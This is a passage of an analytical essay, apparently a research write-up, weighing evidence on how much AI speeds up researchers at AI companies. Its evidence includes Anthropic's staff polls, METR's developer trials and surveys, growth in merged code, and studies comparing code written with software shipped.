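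### What 4× means in the March poll

In its March poll, Anthropic told staff to count extra output on core team projects that they would have done with or without AI. Taken literally, this wording describes uplift on old tasks. If staff read it that way and answered accurately, 4× would be a lower bound on the value uplift, meaning that AI would be at least as useful to these researchers as working four times as fast.

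In the write-up of its own survey of technical workers, METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are instead thinking of the tasks they do now, after moving towards work that AI speeds up a lot but that matters less. If so, 4× would be an upper bound, and the value uplift could be much lower.

The wording allows this because it limits which projects people should count, and a project can contain very different tasks with AI than without it. Suppose that everything the invented team does belongs to a core project. Two members can then follow the instruction and give different answers. One considers the 40 code changes the team would have made in a week without AI. Those changes now take 40 hours instead of 200, so this member calculates that the old week's work as a whole is 1.67 times as fast. The other estimates how long the 200 changes the team made last week would have taken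 by hand, and answers 3×.

METR makes a similar criticism of Tamkin and McCrory, who used conversations with Claude to estimate how much it raises productivity across the economy. They applied the time savings in those conversations to whole categories of work, such as translation and writing memos. METR thinks people probably shift towards the tasks within each category where Claude saves the most time. If they shift far enough, a very large measured speed-up is compatible with a very small gain in value. A "core team project" is also a category within which people could shift in this way.

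The answer also seems too high for uplift on old tasks. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If AI sped up only coding, their uplift on old tasks could never exceed 2×. Even with coding ten times as fast, an uplift of 4× would require all their other work, including meetings, reading and deciding what to try next, to go 2.5 times as fast.

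An uplift of 4× on new tasks is much easier to reach. Under the invented team's value formula, the team would need to make code changes seven times as fast, and its value uplift would be about 2.6×. Cadillac tasks could produce a similar figure with almost no gain in value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI. The poll's instruction should have ruled out a personal website, but a respondent could easily have counted an elaborate dashboard for a core project's data.

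For the typical respondent, then, 4× is more likely an upper bound on value than a lower bound. It could still be a lower bound for an engineer who used to spend nearly the whole week writing code. If some of the 130 respondents answered in one sense and some in the other, their average is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### How to tell the readings apart

Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with AI and which without it. Anthropic could ask staff to make two lists, one of the tasks they did last week and one of the tasks they would have done that week without AI, then estimate how long each list would take with and without AI. This would give both uplifts for every respondent. If the answers averaged 4× for the first list and 2× for the second, the value uplift would be between 2× and 4×, provided the estimates were sound and people used their time well.

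Pollsters can also ask about value directly. In its own survey, METR asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3× when METR asked about speed, while the medians on its questions about value ranged from 1.4× to 2×. One would expect a gap in that direction if people asked about speed think of their new tasks. Anthropic could find out whether its staff do the same by asking them both questions.

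Records of how people spent their time before and after they got AI would also help, because they would show how readily people switch to the tasks AI speeds up. Cunningham calculates the effect of a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take up 10% of the week. If the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest is 2, meaning that people switch readily, output rises by 40% when the 10% is the tasks' share of the week before AI. Output rises by only 8.7% when the 10% is their share after AI, because in that case people spent very little time on them before.

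Cunningham also proposes an experiment that doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own speed. An employer could make people wait a few minutes, or solve a tedious puzzle, before each task they give to AI, and see which tasks they stop doing. If a short delay makes someone drop a task that would have taken days by hand, the task was worth little more to them than the few minutes it used to take with AI.

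## How accurate people's estimates of their own speed-up are

Even if everyone at a company agreed on which kind of uplift to report, each person would still have to estimate how last week would have gone without AI. The only study METR knows of that has checked such estimates against measured times for the same people is its own trial of software developers in early 2025. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

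### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

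METR fixed the list of tasks before the random assignment so that AI couldn't change what people worked on. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or code changes, which can go up without anyone getting more done. Developers in METR's trial could still do a task more thoroughly when they had AI, but those who said they did this slowed down less than the others, so extra thoroughness probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

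When they were allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't have to use AI when they thought it wouldn't help.

| | Change in time with AI | As a multiple of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 1.64× |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61× |
| Developers' own forecast | 24% less | 1.32× |
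| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25× |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84× |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%, because they estimated a speed-up of 1.25 times and the measured figure was 0.84 times.

The developers were much better at predicting how long each task would take than at estimating their speed-up. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

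Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

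The 19% figure predates the much stronger models that developers use in 2026, often as agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. Even in 2025, METR warned against applying the result to other settings, and thought that AI could well speed people up on new projects or in unfamiliar code. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly have found that tasks took anywhere from 55% less time with AI to almost three times as long.

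People's misjudgment of their own speed may have outlasted the slowdown, because in 2026 they still don't see how the same task would have gone without AI. The size of the error could be quite different now, though. Someone who is several times faster with AI is unlikely to think it slows them down, but could easily mistake a 2.5× speed-up for 4×.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The design was nearly the same, but METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that the data were unreliable evidence of how much AI was now helping.

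METR estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (about 1.2× the speed), with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated 4% less time (1.04×), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. By late 2025, many developers relied on agents such as Claude Code, and some no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

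Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts nine of them to 9 hours each and the tenth to 1 hour. The true uplift is 100/82, or 1.22×. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, METR would measure 90/81, or 1.11×, which is about half the gain.

The trial had several other problems, and they don't all push the result the same way:

| Problem | Likely effect on the result |
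|---|---|
| Developers who were most optimistic about AI declined to take part | Speed-up looks too small |
| Participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand | Speed-up looks too small |
| Lower pay made people less willing to work without AI | Speed-up looks too small |
| Some people never finished tasks they had to do without AI | Speed-up looks too small if these were the slowest tasks |
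| People worked on something else while agents were running | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they left out time spent supervising the agent |
| The quality of the work differed with and without AI | Could go either way |
| People chose types of task that suited AI | Time saved overstates the value gained |

METR considered the first three the most serious. It thought they affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing people included the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of an AI developer.

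Trials can also overstate the speed-up from AI, because engineers who have got used to AI may now be slower without it than they were before they had it. *cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 and takes them 20 hours without it now. If the same task takes 4 hours with AI, a trial run today would measure a 5× speed-up, although people are only 2× faster than they were in 2024.

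People's estimates of their own speed-up can also rest on the wrong comparison. A researcher who imagines losing AI tomorrow may rightly expect to be very slow, but whether AI has made research faster depends on how researchers' speed now compares with their speed before they had it.

### The survey of 349 technical workers

METR's survey of technical workers about both speed and value ran from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed companies or teams. The median reported gain was 3× for speed, compared with 1.4× to 2× on the three questions about value.

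Applying the same ratio to the 4× from Anthropic's March poll gives a value uplift between 4 × 1.4/3 and 4 × 2/3, or about 1.9× to 2.7×. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered, and it uses a ratio of medians from a different group of people. It corrects only for the difference between speed and value. If Anthropic's staff also misjudged their speed by as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, dividing by 1.5 as well gives about 1.3× to 1.8×. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55× is in that range, but the second correction is based on only 16 developers, who were using much older tools.

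METR was sceptical of some of the answers it received. Seven respondents gave figures of 10× or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at their answers in detail:

- For two of them, METR could see public results of their work and was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted it could do.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought this was an increase in the quantity of work more than in its value.
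- The last two hadn't given enough information for METR to tell.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more accurate than other people because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

Respondents also estimated how much AI had raised the value of their work in March 2025, and the median was 1.3×. METR notes that this is close to what the developers in its trial believed at about that time. Those developers had in fact slowed down, so the agreement is evidence that people's impressions are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

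The sample has its own biases, since METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better models could account for some of the difference.

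### Transcripts and fixed tasks

A METR researcher tried to avoid the problems of people's poor estimates and their refusal to work without AI by using records of completed work. The researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session without AI. The researcher then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, measured by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

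The time savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13× from person to person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift, for several reasons. People use Claude Code on the tasks where they expect it to help most. The model's estimates were higher than people's own in most of the 34 cases used to check them. One person's code changes included work they wouldn't have done without AI, which made up about 47% of the time the changes were estimated to take by hand. The counting method could also miss time people spent reading code without typing.

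Even accurate estimates would apply only to part of the day. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4× speed and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up, has an overall speed-up of (4 × 4 + 4)/8, or 2.5×.

The person with the largest saving usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents. Running agents in parallel may be a real advantage that METR's trials missed, since METR randomized one task at a time. But the extra tasks people hand to a second or third agent may be less valuable.

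The researcher asked several staff members to estimate their own time savings on the same work, and every answer was lower than the model's estimate. So people's own estimates aren't always the highest available. But these were METR employees, who had particular reason to be careful, and the model's estimates tended to be too high.

Giving participants fixed tasks also avoids the problem, because they can't hold any back. Becker and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Paradis and colleagues inside a company, in which AI made engineers 21% faster on an artificial coding task. That trial is too old and its task too narrow to be much of a check on claims about 2026 models.

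In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active work for the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×.

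Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so METR avoided the refusals that spoiled its second trial. But the pilot compared two models, so it cannot show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Making a script run faster also has a clear measure of success, unlike much of a researcher's work.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

The developers in the 2025 trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing the work they estimated that it had saved 20%. Because their estimates changed so little, the later ones may mostly reflect what they had expected. The outside experts, who hadn't used the tools in the trial, made larger errors.

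Memory probably adds to the error. In METR's screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Someone can easily remember the function that appeared in seconds and forget the half hour of small corrections that followed. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

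Developers' estimates of their own speed-up may be right for them but too high for their company, because they have little reason to subtract the extra days colleagues take to review their code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that the gain did not fully carry through to finished software because code review became a bottleneck. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the figures as 30% more code and an increase in average review time from about 7 days to 10.5.

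Novelty can have a similar effect. People first try a new model on the problems that made them want it, and some of its mistakes come to light only weeks later. Anthropic ran its March poll at most five weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview. New users may also get less out of a tool because they are still learning it, although METR saw no clear improvement during the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

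Many people enjoy working with AI. One developer METR invited back for the second trial was torn about joining, writing "I really like using AI!" People who feel this way may be more likely both to answer a survey about AI and to report a large speed-up.

People can also underestimate their speed-up, because they often underestimate how long a task will take them. Someone who underestimates how long the work would have taken without AI will also underestimate the time AI saved. This could partly explain why METR's staff gave lower figures than GPT-5 did.

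### Whether an AI developer's staff are different

Anthropic's researchers have some real advantages over the people METR studied. They can use models that nobody outside the company has. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model in the autumn of 2026 put their productivity at about 12× on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12× as the top of the range instead of the average.)

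They are also likely to be more skilled with AI and to use it more. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Agent use at such companies can be heavy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. That is a nearly tenfold spread within one company, so the average estimate in an informal poll depends a great deal on who chooses to answer.

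But these researchers also share some of the traits associated with the slowdown in the 2025 trial. They work in a large codebase that many of them know well, and much of what they know about it is probably not written down. Skill with AI tools may also matter less than expected, because developers in that trial who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

Better models and more practice are reasons to think that the true uplift is larger at Anthropic, but not that staff there can measure it more accurately. METR, which examined the company's internal data in the autumn, called the October poll answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. In its own summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR describes the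 reported uplift as dramatic but "challenging to interpret".

The 12× is hard to take literally. If a researcher could do everything in an old 40-hour week 12 times as fast, the week would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and that would have to include all the meetings, reading and thinking that AI doesn't speed up. As with the 4×, the respondents were more likely thinking of the tasks they do now.

The rise from 4× to 12× could still be informative. If staff overestimated by the same factor in March and October, the error would cancel out and their productivity would have tripled. However, the gap between speed and value tends to widen as AI gets better at some tasks than at others, so at least some of the increase probably comes from staff overestimating by more in October than in March.

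OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that is the most they would give up, they think 60% of the team with agents is about as good as the whole team without them, which implies that having agents is about as good as having 1/0.6, or 1.7, times as many people. The calculation is rough, since people may be reluctant to give up colleagues and a team can't reorganise itself in three months. But 1.7× is far below the figures from Anthropic's polls, even though a company would normally need a larger increase in headcount than in speed to get the same benefit.

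### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic has reasons to want a high figure. It sells the tools its staff are rating, and a report that those tools make its own engineers several times as productive is good advertising. It also spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public, and Infobae points out that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data during those preparations.

Anthropic also has reasons to want a low figure. Until November, it used staff surveys to argue that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and crossing that threshold brings more outside scrutiny. The company's February 2026 Risk Report used a survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6. In a review of the report, METR (2026) thought that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic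 had also mistakenly counted one missing response, 6% of the sample, as negative, which favoured the report's conclusion that the risk was very low.

The miscount could have been carelessness, and METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic also has limited incentive to stay under the threshold, because it doesn't have to stop development when a model crosses it. In November the company declared the threshold met while it was selling shares, and the news may well have appealed to investors.

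These incentives probably affect what a company publishes more than what each employee answers. In April, for example, Anthropic announced the 4× figure without giving details of the poll. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, objected that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by the figure or how much it believed it, even though this was almost the only direct public evidence about acceleration. He still considers surveys of employees, managers and leadership one of the best ways to assess the uplift from unreleased models.

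Outside review has only partly solved the problem. METR had access to many of Anthropic's internal records, including surveys of uplift by team. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers.

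## What the growth in merged code says about researchers' output

Companies also keep records of what their staff produce, which don't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging code means adding a finished change to the shared codebase.) Kwa estimates from this figure that Anthropic's researchers probably get more than twice as much done with AI as they would without it. But studies that also measure finished software find that it grows far less than the amount of code does, so his estimate may be too high.

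### What the companies count

The 8× figure counts lines of code. According to Anthropic, lines merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic compares the present with the 2021–2025 average. That average would include a year of rising output, so the two descriptions can't both be exact. Kwa uses 2021–2024 as his baseline.

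He also notes that the 8× is an average over "active contributors", meaning everyone who wrote a merged change in the past twelve months. A few people running many agents could raise this average far above what a typical engineer produces. The average would also rise if people who rarely code stopped contributing, and fall if salespeople started. Kwa doubts that the pool of contributors has shrunk much.

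Anthropic's other figure, that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026, covers only lines that went into production. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

The eightfold increase in merged code supports this. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the other 20% is 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to merge. They are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did in 2024, so Claude probably wrote part of that 20% too.

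Google has put AI's share of its new code at 75%. Like Anthropic's 80%, this figure doesn't measure how much more code the company produces. A team could reach an 80% share by having AI write four-fifths of the same amount of code as before, or by writing as much by hand as before and adding four times as much with AI, which would increase its output fivefold.

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that 8× is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have no obvious reason to pad their code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, some of the early growth came from code that was worse than engineers would have written themselves.

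### From code to research output

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, plan, discuss results and decide what to try. Kwa treats a researcher's output as the product of code and this other work, and starts with a Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *N*^*β* · *O*^(1 − *β*)

*Y* is research output, *N* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. With this function, researchers do best by dividing their time as they did before, however fast coding becomes. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so *O* stays the same. If code grows by a factor *M*, output therefore grows by

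*U* = *M*^*β*

With half of the time spent coding, *U* is 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is an estimate of the serial labour acceleration.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they spent a third, the same 8× gives 2×, and if they spent 70%, it gives 4.3×. Kwa is quite unsure of the true share.

It depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. To test this, Kwa switches to a CES function, in which the elasticity of substitution *σ* can take any value. He assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and derives two equations:

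*U* = [*β* · *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Here *g* is how many times as much code a researcher produces in an hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published *g*, but *M* is 8, so for any value of *σ* the two equations give both *g* and *U*. Three rows of Kwa's results show the pattern:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
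|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

When *σ* is 2, code substitutes well for other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time coding instead of 50%. Because they spend 1.66 times as many hours on it, they only need to code 4.8 times as fast to produce eight times as much code.

When *σ* is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers cut coding to a third of its old hours. To produce eight times the code in that time, they would have to code 23 times as fast. The extra code is worth less in this case, but researchers have far more time for everything else. The two effects nearly cancel, so output barely changes from row to row.

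The match is this close partly by luck. Near *σ* = 1, the effect of changing *σ* is approximately

Δ ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) · [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] · (*σ* − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when *M* is *e*² (about 7.4), which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. If code output reached 20×, the same three elasticities would give 3.4×, 4.5× and 6.0×, so the method becomes less precise as code output grows. Kwa calculates that if the trend was exponential, output had passed 10× by the end of June 2026.

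Still, a count of code is a better starting point than an estimate of coding speed. If we knew only that an hour of coding produced 8× as much code, the three elasticities would give 2.2×, 2.8× and 4.5×. The count narrows the range because it also reflects how much time people chose to spend on coding, and so how much they thought the extra code was worth.

### Why code and other work can't be strict complements

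Someone might object that other work is a hard limit, so a researcher with plenty of code but no extra time to think gets nothing more done. In the model, this means *σ* = 0, where each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions.

But if research needs code and other work in fixed proportion, code output could not have risen eightfold. If AI made coding instant, a researcher who used to spend half the week coding could spend the whole week on other work and get twice as much of it done. That would require only twice as much code, so the researcher would have no reason to write more.

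Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast per hour and still takes up more than 17% of contributors' time, which implies that *σ* is 0.5 or higher. If *σ* were 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of their time.

This argument relies on people writing code only as long as it helps their research. If they also write code because it is easy or enjoyable, the amount of code could rise eightfold even if other work set a hard limit on research progress. The growth in code is therefore evidence against strict complementarity only to the extent that the new code is useful.

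### How much of the new code is useful

In Kwa's basic model, every line of code is worth the same. But AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that an expensive training run depends on. He therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes, and assumes the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, an eightfold rise in lines implies speed-ups of 22.6× on low-stakes code and 2.8× on high-stakes code, and their output rises 2.49×. When he varies the low-stakes share from 30% to 90%, he gets between 2.33× and 2.66×.

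AI also tends to use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long with AI. Dividing the 8× rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4× rise. The model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher output of 1.84× to 2.08×.

The correction is rough, since the confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57 and the models are now old. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by more than about a factor of two, because much of the growth came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. He has also heard that the newer models aren't much wordier than the ones before them, but he allows that code could become more bloated once people are too busy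 to read it.

Barely useful code is a harder problem. The model accounts for some of it, because the value of extra code falls quickly when *σ* is low, but it doesn't account for people who write more code than is good for their research. Kwa expects this misallocation to get worse as AI speeds up coding further, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

Assuming researchers spend half their time coding, their output has grown less than 2× only if useful code has grown less than 4×. For that to be true, at least half of the lines that Anthropic's staff now merge would have to be padding or close to worthless, which Kwa thinks is unlikely. He notes that his model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and that making that work 1.3 times as fast would raise the model's result from 2.83× to 3.22×. His central estimate is about 2.5×.

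Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, found it plausible that a single researcher was twice as productive but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5× as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, leaving roughly 2.5× as much real code. The square-root rule then gives 1.6×, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55× for Mythos Preview. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

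Rush's correction is as speculative as Kwa's, since neither could inspect the code. The plausible range is therefore from about 1.6× to somewhat over 3×, before allowing for other values of *β*. That range is below the 4× from Anthropic's March poll, although the code figure covers slightly later months, when staff had used the model for longer.

### Following code to finished software

Writing code is the first stage of a longer process. On most projects, a developer groups related changes into a commit and submits one or more commits for review as a pull request. The team merges the pull requests it accepts and packages the merged code as a release that people can install. Someone has to check and combine the work at each stage, so a large increase in code written may lead to a much smaller increase in releases.

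*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company did not limit their use of AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

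Not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The immediate jump was about 12%, and most of the gain built up with use. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

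The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, though some of those fixes may have been for bugs that AI introduced. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. From these checks, He and colleagues conclude that developers weren't gaming the target, but none of the checks measures what the extra code was worth.

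The cost was in review. The number of pull requests rose 3.1× while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5×, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company increasingly used AI reviewers instead:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

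The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, might not affect that share for years.

Similarly, Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before anyone can merge it, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automated review lets a company merge more code, but people then know less about the code they are building on. A researcher who later gets a strange result may have to spend the saved time working out whether the idea or the code caused it.

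Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the process further, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier. They then added up the effects of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside a developer and of agents that work on their own:

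| Stage | Output relative to before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits went up by 180% and releases by only 30%. Part of that gap exists because Demirer and colleagues don't count any effect on releases from agents that work on their own. Without those agents, commits still go up by about 140% and releases by 30%, so most of the gap remains.

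They found the same pattern among software users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But across the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, total use of new apps in their first three months was flat or falling. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

### What the gap means for Anthropic's figure

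Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, to 8.4×, which is close to Anthropic's 8×. Pull requests rose to only 1.65× and releases to 1.2×.

Applying the square-root rule to the 8.4× growth in lines of code gives 2.9×, far more than the growth in releases. The 1.65× growth in pull requests gives 1.3×, which is much closer. This suggests that lines of code are a poor starting measure, because they grow much faster than pull requests. He et al. also found that lines changed grew faster than pull requests, though by a smaller margin. Counting merged pull requests per Anthropic researcher would probably give a lower and more reliable estimate than Kwa's.

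There are several reasons not to apply the GitHub result directly to Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues averaged percentage gains across developers, which gives people who rarely code as much weight as professionals. Among developers using agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so someone could publish updates as often as before but put twice as much into each.

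Researchers can also skip some of the later stages that slow down commercial software, because a script that runs one experiment can be useful the day it's written, even if nobody else ever uses it. But they still have to run the experiment and interpret the result. Anthropic reports an "explosion" of new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue, and the ones it doesn't pursue are comparable to apps that nobody downloads.

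The two analyses also seem to disagree about how well code can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, below the minimum of 0.5 that Kwa considers plausible. At 0.25, unlimited output from one stage could raise output at the next by at most 1.59×, if people put no more effort into that stage. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times as fast.

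Different definitions explain some of this difference. Demirer and colleagues look at two successive stages and hold human effort at the second fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move their time to where it is most useful. The 0.25 also comes only from autocomplete tools used in 2022. Newer agents help with pull requests as well as lines of code, and their measured effects at the middle stages are larger than the 0.25 would predict. The bottleneck therefore appears to be moving to later stages as the tools improve.

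Low-value code could explain the rest of the disagreement. If much of Anthropic's new code adds little to its research, the true elasticity could be lower than Kwa's minimum even if coding has not become hundreds of times as fast. His estimate of researchers' output would then also be too high.

### The share of work that AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that it belongs to a set of measures that the company plans to update regularly. The R&D Automation Index rates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

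- *AL3:* AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- *AL4:* AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- *AL5:* AI works with no human involvement, from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5. To build the index, Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other work records. This method doesn't depend on staff estimating their own speed, but the ratings could still exaggerate Claude's role if the messages do. The index could also change if Anthropic changes the rating model, even if the work stays the same.

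In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The rise is good evidence that people now trust Claude with more of the work. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because the levels describe who does the work, not how long people spend on it.

A rough calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that the index measures shares of the time that people used to spend on the work:

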